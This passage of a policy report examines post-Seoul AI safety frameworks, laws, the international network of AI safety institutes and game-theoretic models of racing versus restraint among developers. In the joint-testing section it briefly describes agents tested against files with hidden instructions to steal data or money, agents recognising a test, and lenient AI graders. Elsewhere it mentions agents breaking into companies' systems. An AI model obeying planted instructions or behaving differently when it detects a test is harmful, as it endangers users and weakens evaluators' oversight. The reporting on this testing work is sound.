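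Governments caused some of the other delays. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request and opened it to the public on 9 July, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The companies' beliefs about each other had little to do with either delay.

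Nobody appears to have documented a case in which a company that adopted its framework after Seoul then withheld a model for crossing a threshold. This is weaker evidence against the frameworks than it sounds, because a company whose model fails an internal test can fix the problem and release the model a month later without telling anyone. Smaller developers such as Cohere and Naver may also never have built a model dangerous enough to reach a threshold. But if the summits did produce restraint of this kind, rivals could not see it, so it would have done little to make them hold back too.

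### Would the companies have done it anyway?

The 13 original signatories that did not already have a framework are the best test of Seoul's effect. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with a framework. These were presumably the three early adopters and Magic, which did not join the Seoul commitments until the following February.

By December 2025, seven of the 13 companies that had promised something new had published a framework: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI.

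The timing suggests that companies published frameworks partly because of the promise. At the deadline, the Midas scorecard rated ten of the 16 companies fully or partially compliant, and ten months later METR's list also included ten. If these are the same ten, as seems likely, the number with a framework rose from three to ten in the five months before the Paris summit and then stopped rising. Customers and investors care about safety all year round, so their concern would not explain why the frameworks appeared just before a diplomatic deadline.

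Comparisons with companies that did not sign are less helpful. Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI all made the White House commitments but not the Seoul ones, and none of them is on METR's list. Their absence is weak evidence that signing had an effect, because most of them were not trying to build the most capable general-purpose models and so had little reason to write a framework for the dangers of such models.

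The nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index are closer competitors. A panel of seven experts graded them on 37 indicators in six areas, including a separate grade for frameworks:

| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Framework | Framework grade | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Before Seoul | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Before Seoul | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Before Seoul | C | C |
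| Meta | Yes | After Seoul | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | None | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | None | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | After Seoul | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | None | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | None | F | F |

The three companies that had frameworks before Seoul have the best ones, and the two that wrote theirs afterwards did worse. Alibaba never signed, yet it got a better overall grade than xAI and Mistral, which did. Nine companies are too few for statistics, and the grades depend partly on matters outside the Seoul commitments, such as whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. The panel also had to rely on public information and companies' survey answers. Still, if signing had brought careless companies closer to the standard of careful ones, we would expect the grades to show some sign of it.

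*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, broke the eight pledges into 30 indicators and checked whether each of 16 companies had published evidence of meeting them by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average was only 17% for protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a model. Here too, some companies may have done more than they disclosed, since most of the pledges did not require them to publish anything.

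Early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, tended to score higher. This could be because careful companies sign first or because signing makes companies more careful. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after signing to explain what they did, partly to show whether they had changed anything. Nobody required such a report after Seoul, so outsiders have had to use dates and documents to work out whether the companies changed anything.

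If Seoul caused seven companies to publish frameworks, it may have done so by putting their reputations at risk rather than by making them trust their rivals. Missing a public deadline can embarrass a company, and scorecards like Midas's make that more likely. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluations, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. A company gives up much less by writing a framework than by delaying a model, so a modest concern for reputation could be enough to make it publish a framework even if it intended to race.

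Companies may also have hoped to show that regulation was unnecessary. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI opposed California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, and that Google DeepMind was "largely uncooperative on policy". Opposition to binding rules fits this explanation. But a company could object to a particular bill for many other reasons, and Anthropic, which had the best-graded framework, was generally positive about regulation.

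The number of published frameworks stalled. By mid-2026, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the largest companies had weakened key commitments, some by making their pledges to pause depend on competitors. If confidence in rivals had been the main cause, more companies might have joined in as each new framework appeared, and the early adopters might have tightened their limits. Seoul probably got several companies to publish a document, but there is no record of it getting any of them to hold back a model.

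### Parallel promises in China

In December 2024 a group of Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made their own safety commitments through a domestic industry alliance. DeepSeek had not joined the Seoul commitments, so the norm of making public safety promises had spread to at least one important developer beyond the Seoul signatories.

The practice of publishing a framework spread less well. By June 2026, none of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu had published one, although Zhipu had signed the commitments at Seoul. Joining the international commitments therefore made no visible difference among these three companies. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute called the safety commitments signed by companies without frameworks "generic and used only as a reference".

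Chinese companies still operate under national laws, local rules and technical standards, and the institute attributes much of their safety record to these. It complains that leaving the matter entirely to the government amounts to "complete passivity". But Beijing's rules may be a better guide than anything DeepSeek has promised for a foreign rival trying to predict what the company will do with a dangerous model.

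Separate domestic pledges also create less common knowledge than a joint one. At Seoul, American companies and Zhipu agreed to the same text at the same meeting, and each could see that the others had. DeepSeek's domestic pledge gave American companies no comparable assurance, and probably few of their executives read it.

### When frameworks became law

METR introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September, two months before Bletchley. Lawmakers have since made the voluntary practice mandatory.

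The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks. Developers can show they comply by signing a Code of Practice, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria. The code is stricter about thresholds than the Seoul commitments are. A company must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one its model has not yet reached, so that it cannot describe only dangers it has already accepted.

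Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds, and to "implement" and "comply with" it. Stelling and colleagues report that companies can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to disclose what their frontier models can do. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by including independent audits.

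Just Security points out that neither the California nor the New York law lets regulators halt a release or demand particular safeguards. In Europe, where enforcement began in August 2026, the rules require companies to reduce systemic risks but do not specify by how much. Each company therefore still mostly decides for itself what it will hold back, as it did under the Seoul commitments.

The new penalties may also be too small to make the promises credible. In the assurance game, a promise separates sincere companies from those that plan to race only if the penalty for breaking it is above 1, which is what a company that plans to race gains when its rival holds back instead of racing. If that gain is worth $500 million, a $1 million fine is a penalty of 0.002. Lawsuits, bad publicity and repeated violations could add to the penalty. But a company can reduce its risk of being penalized by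 promising less, because California mainly holds it to a document it wrote itself. The European requirement for measurable tiers limits this somewhat.

The laws already seem to influence what companies publish. xAI (2025) updated its framework on 30 December, just before SB 53 took effect, and said the new version complied with the law. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

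The European rules make it harder to test the summits' effect using recent conduct. A company that keeps to its limits in 2026 may be doing so to avoid a fine, and its rivals may trust it more because it could be fined. The period from May 2024 to the end of 2025 is a better test of how much expectations could influence companies without penalties, although companies could already see the European rules coming.

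Seoul may have helped bring about these laws. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company commits to a specific measure, others find it harder to dismiss the measure as impractical. Legislators, too, could have found it harder to do so when looking at ten frameworks instead of three. In that case the summit would have affected the race by changing the payoffs, which can work even in a prisoner's dilemma if the penalties are large enough. But three leading developers had shown before Seoul that a company could write such a document, and legislators might have needed no further proof.

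## Mediators and the network of safety institutes

Under the Seoul commitments, each company decides for itself whether its model is safe enough, and its rivals learn little about how it decided. An outside body could help by recommending what each company should do or by reporting what the others have done. Game theorists call a body that makes recommendations a mediator, and they have worked out which recommendations self-interested players will follow without any threat of punishment. The summits' closest equivalent to such an outside body is the international network of government institutes that study and test AI models.

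### Advice that both firms want to follow

Suppose two firms each have a finished model and must choose whether to release it or wait, without seeing the other's choice. A firm that releases alone takes the market. If both release, the combined danger cancels all their gains.

| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A releases** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each firm would rather release if it knew the other was waiting, and wait if it knew the other was releasing. Game theorists call this chicken, which differs from both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma.

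In two of its equilibria, one firm releases and the other waits. In a third equilibrium, each firm waits with probability 2/3. Waiting then has an expected payoff of 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 = 14/3, and releasing has the same expected payoff, 7 × 2/3 = 14/3, so neither firm can gain by changing its odds. But one time in nine, both firms release and get nothing.

Now a mediator prepares three cards. One has both firms waiting, one has only A releasing, and one has only B releasing. The mediator draws a card at random and tells each firm its own part but not the other's. Both firms know what is on the three cards.

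- If A hears "release", it knows that B heard "wait". Releasing brings 7 and waiting brings 6, so A releases.
- If A hears "wait", B is equally likely to have heard "wait" or "release". Waiting is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and releasing is worth (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so A waits.

The same holds for B. Both firms obey, they never release together, and each expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5, which is more than 14/3.

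Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, used this game to illustrate an idea he had introduced in 1974. A correlated equilibrium is a set of probabilities for the mediator's draw such that no player gains by disobeying if the others obey. Let p(a, b) be the probability that the mediator tells A to do a and B to do b, and let u(a, b) be A's payoff when they do so. For every action a that A might hear, and every alternative a′, A's obedience requires

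Σ_b p(a, b) × [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0.

The sum runs over everything B might have heard. The condition means that once A has heard its instruction and worked out what B probably heard, no other action has a higher expected payoff. The same condition must hold for B with B's payoffs. For "wait" in the example, A's sum is 1/3 × (6 − 7) + 1/3 × (2 − 0) = 1/3, so A obeys.

The scheme works only if the mediator can keep the card secret. If it read aloud a card that told both firms to wait, each would know that the other planned to wait, so each would release. A public draw could pick between the two one-sided equilibria with equal probability, but each firm's expected payoff would then be only 4.5, which is less than it gets when both firms choose at random without a mediator.

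Even with secret recommendations, no mediator can get the firms to the 6 each that they would earn by always waiting. The mediator could favor the card that tells both firms to wait, drawing it half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time. Each firm's expected payoff would then be 5.25. At those odds, a firm told to wait would be indifferent between obeying and releasing, so if the mediator drew that card any more often, the firm would release.

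The firms must also agree on the odds of each card, and the right message has to reach them. *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) points out that the usual account assumes a mediator that never makes mistakes, while real communication channels are rarely free of error. Forges and Ray (2024), in *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*, review laboratory experiments with mediators and find that a vast majority of participants follow the recommendations, although it is hard to tell why.

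### What a mediator can add in the other games

In the assurance game from the start of this report, mutual restraint gives each company 4, the highest payoff in the table. A mediator therefore can't do better than recommend restraint to both companies every time, and it has no reason to do so privately. The obedience condition for "restrain" reduces to the earlier threshold, because a company will follow the advice only if it thinks there is at least a 2/3 chance that the other has heard and accepted it too. A public announcement makes that easier to believe. But like a focal point, it only selects an existing equilibrium, whereas the secret draw in chicken creates one that the companies could not reach by themselves.

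Advice fails completely in a prisoner's dilemma. Aumann gives an example in which two players would get 2 each by cooperating and 1 each by defecting, while a lone defector would get 6 and the other player 0. If they tossed a coin to decide who should defect, each would expect 3, more than the 2 from mutual cooperation. But the player chosen to cooperate would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it would defect.

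A mediator has more power if the players bind themselves to its decision before they hear it. Forges and Ray describe a game in which self-interested players end up with 3 each and no private advice can improve on this. If each can commit in advance to play whatever the mediator draws, both sign up and expect 4 each, because a player that stayed out while the other signed would expect at most 8/3. For AI companies, this would mean letting an outside body decide whether to release a model. It would still not solve a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if a company's rival stayed bound even when the company didn't sign, since the company could then stay out, race and do better whatever the mediator chose for the rival.

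An outside body could also check what companies have done, which is a different job from recommending an action or announcing a shared signal:

| Job | What a developer learns | Where it can help |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending an action in private | What it should do itself | Chicken |
| Announcing a shared signal | What everyone else has heard | Assurance game |
| Verifying conduct | What its rivals have done | Assurance game with little trust; repeated prisoner's dilemma |

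Verification need not be perfect to be useful. Suppose company A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is holding back, which is too low for A to do the same in the assurance game. An inspector visits B and reports to A before A chooses. The inspector never raises a false alarm, but misses half of all breaches. After a clean report, the chance that B is holding back is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 75%,

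and A holds back too. Any inspector that caught more than a quarter of breaches would have been good enough. If A had started at 30%, the inspector would have had to catch almost 80% of them. The report also has to arrive in time, since a breach pays better the longer it stays hidden.

### What the network has produced

The network grew out of the Seoul summit. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the EU announced a "shared ambition" to build it. They listed steps they might take together, such as creating tests, monitoring accidents and sharing information about models' abilities and risks "as appropriate".

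Six months later the institutes met in San Francisco. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) names ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had joined the Seoul statement but did not become members in their own right, while Kenya became a member without having joined the Seoul statement. The members describe themselves as technical organisations and set four priorities: research, common practices for testing, shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. They qualify all four with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The mission statement does not mention advising companies on whether to release a model.

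The members have run three joint tests. Before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, on school mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in fourteen languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that they used tests that were probably too easy because they wanted to learn about working together rather than find new results about the model.

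The institutes learned that small differences in method can change scores considerably. On the mathematics test, the model scored 96.4% in the American run, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in Singapore's. The institutes compared their code and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its answers in different ways. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On the reading comprehension test, the American team wrote more detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step. The model scored 82.7 in that run, more than nine points higher than in Britain's.

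The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. According to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and every other member except the United States took part. American officials also did not take part in the third exercise, though the Australian government lists them among the attendees of the July 2025 meeting where the network discussed the findings.

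That third exercise tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as making a fake identity. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file with hidden instructions to steal data or money. The larger model handled about 46% of the tasks safely on average, and the smaller one about 23%. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task, and some failures came from faulty tools or translations, so these figures don't measure danger alone.

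Two other models graded the agents' work, and people then checked the grades. The AI grades differed from the human ones in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, usually because the AI grades were too lenient. For example, the AI judges classed an agent's task of moving money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Agents also sometimes recognised that they were in a simulation. One produced false personal data while advising that such simulations be used responsibly. This complicates verification because an agent that recognises a test may behave differently outside it.

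Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) led a separate strand on hacking, in which British, Australian and EU testers ran two open models through existing tests. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that raising the amount of text an agent could process from 2.5 to 5 million tokens led to almost no extra successes. However, the agents met faults in the test machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate what they could do. In both strands, participants cared more about how to test agents than about how these models performed.

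In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight points on which the members agreed, for instance that testers should state their aims in advance and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. The members had not settled which findings testers should share. The United States was still a member, and its standards agency, NIST, also published the points of agreement in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

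The network's first full guidance followed in July 2026, when the members met in Seoul. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers how outside testers can choose existing tests, draw out a model's full abilities and score the answers by machine. It does not cover attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of agents, tests of how a model tends to behave, or the interpretation of results, although shared approaches to interpretation were among the network's original priorities. Setting a limit on dangerous models requires interpretation, because somebody has to decide which score is too high.

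Sorting these outputs by the three jobs gives the following:

| Output | Recommends an action to developers | Gives developers a shared signal | Verifies developers' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Statement of Intent | No | Only that governments want common tests | No |
| Mission statement | No | Only that the institutes plan to work together | No |
| Joint tests | No | Lessons about method | No, but good practice for it |
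| Points of agreement, February 2026 | No, they address testers | A common idea of good testing | No |
| Guidance, July 2026 | No, it addresses testers | The same, in more detail | No, but it makes results easier to compare |

So far the network has not acted as a mediator in Aumann's sense. Its public documents give developers a shared view of how to run a test, but a developer who reads all of them will still not know whether its rivals intend to hold anything back.

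### Whether the network could become a mediator

The network would need to see models before their release to recommend or verify restraint, but its founding texts give it no right to do so. In the first joint test the institutes used a model that was already public, and in the third they withheld the names of the models, so no developer could learn anything about a particular rival. Individual institutes have better access. Anthropic and Google, for example, have given models to the British institute. But that access depends on what each company is willing to hand over, and the network's members have promised to share the test results with one another only "as appropriate".

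Access has been improving outside the network. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to letting outside evaluators see their operations, and considers how to make the results useful. The distinction between access and evidence matters for restraint because a test shows what a model can do but reveals little about what its developer is doing. A company with a very dangerous model may be withholding it, while a company with a weaker one may be rushing to release it without safeguards. An institute would have to know about training schedules, safeguards and release decisions to tell which company was keeping its promise. Sharing only the test scores could even lead hostile rivals to take more risks with safety, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

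Developers would also have to trust the mediator. Suppose A suspects that an institute secretly favours B and may advise A to hold back while leaving B free to race. In the assurance game, A would get 0 instead of 4 if this happened, so it would ignore the advice if it thought the chance of this was above 1/3. The network's members are government bodies, and several of their governments want their own companies to succeed. Developers in the US and elsewhere might worry about what another country's institute would tell its ministers.

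The members' preference for openness reduces this worry but creates another. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) links to a paper by the Canadian institute that, in AISI's summary, argues for as much transparency as possible, except about details that could help people misuse a model. Openness suits an assurance game, where developers gain from hearing the same thing, but in a game like chicken it would stop the mediator's advice from working. It may also make companies less forthcoming, because they will show inspectors more if they expect them to keep their secrets.

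The network's most obvious gap is China, which is not a member. Frontier models cross borders, as the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) acknowledges, and an American company that fears DeepSeek or Alibaba gains little from an assurance about Google. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul commitments, but no institute in the network answers to their government. Even if every member cooperated fully, the network could verify the conduct of only some of the competing developers.

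Adding China would be difficult as well. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that tests for biological or nuclear dangers draw on secrets that could leak to the other side, and that joint safety research can make a rival's models more capable. They consider verification methods and shared protocols better suited to cooperation between rivals. If they are right, China could help develop ways of checking an agreement without joining every test the institutes run. American and Chinese researchers already collaborate with each other more than those of any other pair of countries. Their governments had done much less by early 2025, although they held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and agreed that November to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.

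### Whether measurement has to come first

In the network's defence, nobody can verify compliance with a limit until the inspectors agree on how to measure it. Suppose an agreement had required developers to withhold any model that scored above 93% on the mathematics test in the first exercise. Llama 3.1 would have passed inspection in Singapore and failed it in London and Washington, so a developer allowed to choose its inspector could have avoided the limit by choosing Singapore. The institutes found and fixed the error because they had run the test together when no agreement depended on the result. During a real dispute, each side might have suspected the other of cheating.

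There are precedents from the Cold War and after. Bucknall and colleagues recount that American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear weapons in the Joint Verification Experiment, and that this helped the two governments make progress on arms control. Under the later Open Skies Treaty, countries let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory. The parties agreed in advance on the type and resolution of the sensors, and the observed country could inspect the plane before takeoff or supply its own. Rivals accepted these flights partly because they knew the limits of what the sensors could record. Agreed tests of AI models might reassure companies in a similar way.

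Soviet and American scientists were testing instruments for agreements their governments wanted, while the network's mission statement names no limit that its measurements would help verify. Its guidance is for outside testers, whose results are meant to help businesses and governments decide how to adopt AI. Such tests might help a bank choose a chatbot, for example, but they may not help anyone detect a hidden breach of an agreement.

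The order of work also matters because the models are changing faster than the guidance. The institutes published their first full guidance 20 months after their launch, and it leaves out tests of agents, although the third exercise had produced some lessons about these a year earlier. In the month the guidance came out, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems. AISI says the network's next guidance will emphasize agents, as one would hope if the early work was meant to prepare for harder work.

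But governments may not have to wait for precise measurements. If institutes can disagree by five points, developers could agree to stop five points below the level that worries them. This margin would hold back some harmless models, but better tests would shrink it. Whether developers would accept the margin depends on how sure they are that their rivals will keep to it too, and they can't learn that from more accurate tests of their own models.

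## How much doubt is enough to break restraint

Developers can rarely be certain what their rivals will do, but restraint can still make sense when they have some doubt. In the assurance game from the start of the report, a company should hold back as long as it thinks the chance that its rival will race is below 1/3. That margin shrinks quickly as the number of rivals grows. It also depends on how a company would respond to a rival that raced, and some companies have begun writing such responses into their safety frameworks.

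### Why racing is the safer bet

Suppose company A thinks company B is equally likely to show restraint or race. Restraint is worth (4 + 0)/2 = 2 to A on average and racing is worth (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5, so A races. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who published a general theory of equilibrium selection in 1988, called the equilibrium that wins this kind of comparison *risk-dominant*. Lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Global Games* (2024) explain that in a game with two players and two choices, this is roughly the equilibrium whose action does best against a rival who is equally likely to make either choice.

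Racing wins because a company that misjudges its rival loses twice as much by holding back as by racing. If it races and the rival holds back, it gets 3 instead of 4, but if it holds back and the rival races, it gets 0 instead of 2.

Both companies still prefer mutual restraint. According to Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, Harsanyi and Selten gave this shared preference priority over risk dominance. Their theory would therefore predict restraint here, but people in experiments often choose the safer option.

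Fairly small changes in the payoffs can make restraint the safer bet. If a company that held back alone got 1.5 instead of 0, it would need only a 1/3 chance that its rival would also hold back. A penalty for racing of slightly more than 0.5 would also make restraint safer than racing. Restraint is already risk-dominant with Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, where a state needs only a 1/9 chance that the other will cooperate.

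Nobody has measured how much a developer loses by holding back alone, but one recent case is suggestive. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic postponed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorized hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said he might extend the delay in January. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news. This suggests that investors did not expect Anthropic to lose its position over six weeks, though shares can rise for unrelated reasons. Investors might have reacted differently to a delay of a year, or to one by a company that was already behind.

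### Six firms instead of two

Now suppose that six firms are at the frontier and that one racer is enough to spoil restraint for everyone. A firm that holds back gets 4 if the other five do too, and 0 otherwise. A firm that races gets 3 if the other five hold back, and 2 otherwise. If each rival holds back with probability q, independently of the rest, all five do so with probability q⁵. Restraint pays only if

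4q⁵ > 3q⁵ + 2(1 − q⁵), which simplifies to q⁵ > 2/3, or q > 0.922.

A firm that is 90% sure of each rival should therefore race, because the chance that all five will hold back is only 59%.

| Firms at the frontier | Confidence needed in each rival |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 82% |
| 6 | 92% |
| 16, as at Seoul | 97% |

These figures assume that the rivals decide independently. If each of the five is 80% likely to hold back, all five do so only 33% of the time. If they all react the same way to the same news, the figure is 80%, which is more than enough. A summit that gave every developer the same guidance could therefore make restraint more attractive by linking their decisions, even if it made no single developer more trustworthy.

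The other assumption is that restraint stops being a firm's best choice if even one rival races. If it were still the best choice with one racer among the five rivals, a firm would need to be only about 77% sure that each rival would hold back. Which assumption is more realistic depends on what the firms fear. Any one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, but a small rival that races may take very few customers from the others.

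### Large and small groups in the laboratory

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known experiments on this problem. As Crawford describes the design, students at Texas A&M University each chose an effort from 1 to 7 without communicating. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each point of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each point of their own effort. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. But a student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. Any effort is an equilibrium if the whole group chooses it.

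| Setting | What happened |
|---|---|
| Groups of 14 to 16 | 72% of students reached the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| The same groups, with effort made free | 84% chose the highest effort at once, and 96% by the fifth round |
| The same groups, with the cost restored | 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds |
| Fixed pairs | 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds |
| Pairs that changed every round | No clear trend |

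The large groups again failed to sustain high effort when the cost returned, even though almost every student had just been choosing the highest effort. Their success when effort was free gave them little confidence that they could repeat it once effort was costly. AI companies may have the same difficulty moving from publishing safety frameworks to delaying profitable models.

The students in the fixed pairs had already played in the large groups, so a bad start did not prevent them from cooperating later. With the same partner every round, a student could also choose high effort to encourage the other to follow. Crawford thinks this was the only setting where students tried to influence one another's later choices. A race with two leaders might therefore be much easier to restrain than a race with six.

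In related experiments, payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest, so one careless member could not drag the others down. With few exceptions, these groups of nine settled within ten rounds on their initial median effort. If AI development resembled this game, an early summit could matter a great deal, because developers' first moves would tend to last. A good start would do little to prevent a collapse if payoffs depended on the lowest effort instead.

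These students could not talk to each other, and the experiments with messages showed that talking helps. The students also knew exactly what each outcome was worth, which AI developers do not.

### How slight uncertainty can decide the outcome

Even tiny uncertainty about payoffs can matter. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) explains why with an investment example that applies equally well to restraint. Racing is worth 0 to a company whatever its rival does. Restraint is worth θ if the rival also holds back and θ − 1 if the rival races. Whatever its rival does, each company holds back if θ is above 1 and races if θ is below 0. Between 0 and 1, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria.

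Now suppose neither company knows θ exactly. Each has a private estimate that is slightly off, and the two errors are unrelated.

1. A company whose estimate is below 0 races.
2. A company whose estimate is just above 0 thinks there is nearly an even chance that its rival's estimate is below 0, in which case the rival will race. Restraint would gain it almost nothing if the rival joined in and cost it almost 1 if the rival did not, so it races too.
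3. Its rival can work this out. A company with a slightly higher estimate therefore has reason to fear that its rival will race, so it races as well, and the argument continues upwards.
4. The same argument runs downwards from 1. A company with an estimate just below 1 thinks there is at least a nearly even chance that its rival will certainly hold back, so it holds back too.

The two chains of reasoning meet at 1/2. A company races when its estimate is below a threshold. If the typical error is 0.1, the first step raises this threshold from 0 to about 0.15, the second to 0.25 and the third to 0.31. Smaller errors mean more steps, but the end point is the same.

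If θ is 0.4 and the errors are tiny, both companies race, even though they are almost certain that they are in an assurance game and would both rather have 0.4 each than nothing.

Restraint also becomes the safer bet at the dividing line of 1/2. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) proved that this holds for two-player, two-choice games in general. As the errors shrink towards zero, the players end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium, which, with the payoffs in this report, is racing. The argument needs each company to consider it possible, however unlikely, that its rival would race no matter what. That condition seems easy to meet, since researchers still disagree about whether AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma.

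Players don't have to follow every step, because Morris and Shin show that in games with many players they can treat every possible share of cooperating rivals as equally likely and choose the best response. Applied roughly to the six firms, this gives each number of restrained rivals from zero to five a probability of 1/6. The expected payoff is then 4/6, or about 0.7, for restraint and about 2.2 for racing.

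If payoffs and slight private doubts already determine the outcome, the summits could not have selected an equilibrium just by changing expectations. They would have had to change the payoffs, or at least what companies believe about them. But Morris and Shin also explain that models tend to have several equilibria when everybody knows the payoffs and knows that everybody else does. A summit could bring developers closer to that situation by giving them a shared account of the danger, and expectations would again affect the outcome.

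Shared information also has more influence than its content alone would justify. Suppose a public report rates the danger of a new kind of model at 8 out of 10, while a company's own tests suggest 4. If the company considers both equally reliable, it estimates the danger at 6. Its rival has read the same report and run its own tests, and the company expects those tests to suggest 6 as well. It therefore expects the rival's overall estimate to be halfway between 8 and 6, or 7. The report has half the weight in the company's estimate of the danger and three-quarters in its estimate of what the rival believes.

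Morris and Shin use this effect to explain why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers repeat what everyone already knows. The effect could help a summit, but it also gives extra weight to bad news. If a government walks out of a summit, or a leading company loosens its safeguards, every developer learns of it and knows that its rivals have too. In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), they found that more public information always helps people who have no useful private information, but may do harm when people already have some. An error in a report that everyone relies on misleads them all at once.

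### What people did in a simulated AI race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested some of this directly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, each playing a company in a race against one other. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

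Only a player who won or tied risked a "setback", which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. For instance, a winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's taste for gambling, measured beforehand, to predict their choices. Neither prediction held. People chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and 64% of the time in a 10% group that the researchers added after seeing the early results.

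The payoffs make the first result more surprising. Suppose players could only play Safe throughout or Unsafe throughout, and let r be the maximum risk. Two safe players expect 59 points each, while a lone unsafe player expects (1 − r) × 121.6, so mutual safety is stable when r is at least about 0.515. Two unsafe players expect (1 − r) × 68 each, while a lone safe player expects 5.4, so mutual unsafe play is stable when r is at most about 0.921. Between these limits, both outcomes are equilibria, as in an assurance game.

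Both groups that the researchers had planned to compare fall in this range, but risk dominance makes opposite predictions for them. Under the paper's payoffs, a player in the 60% group should play Safe only if at least 68% sure that the rival will, which is almost the same as the threshold in this report's game. A player in the 90% group needs to be only 3% sure. People behaved almost identically in the two groups, which counts against using risk dominance to predict what real competitors will do.

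Players had more than two options, which complicates the comparison. Someone who plays Unsafe once and then copies the rival can beat an always-safe player by half a step at very little risk, so playing Safe unconditionally is never an equilibrium in the fuller game. But the only equilibrium of that game at 90% is for both players to start with Safe and then copy each other, which would mean no unsafe play, so the participants were much less careful than their own interests required.

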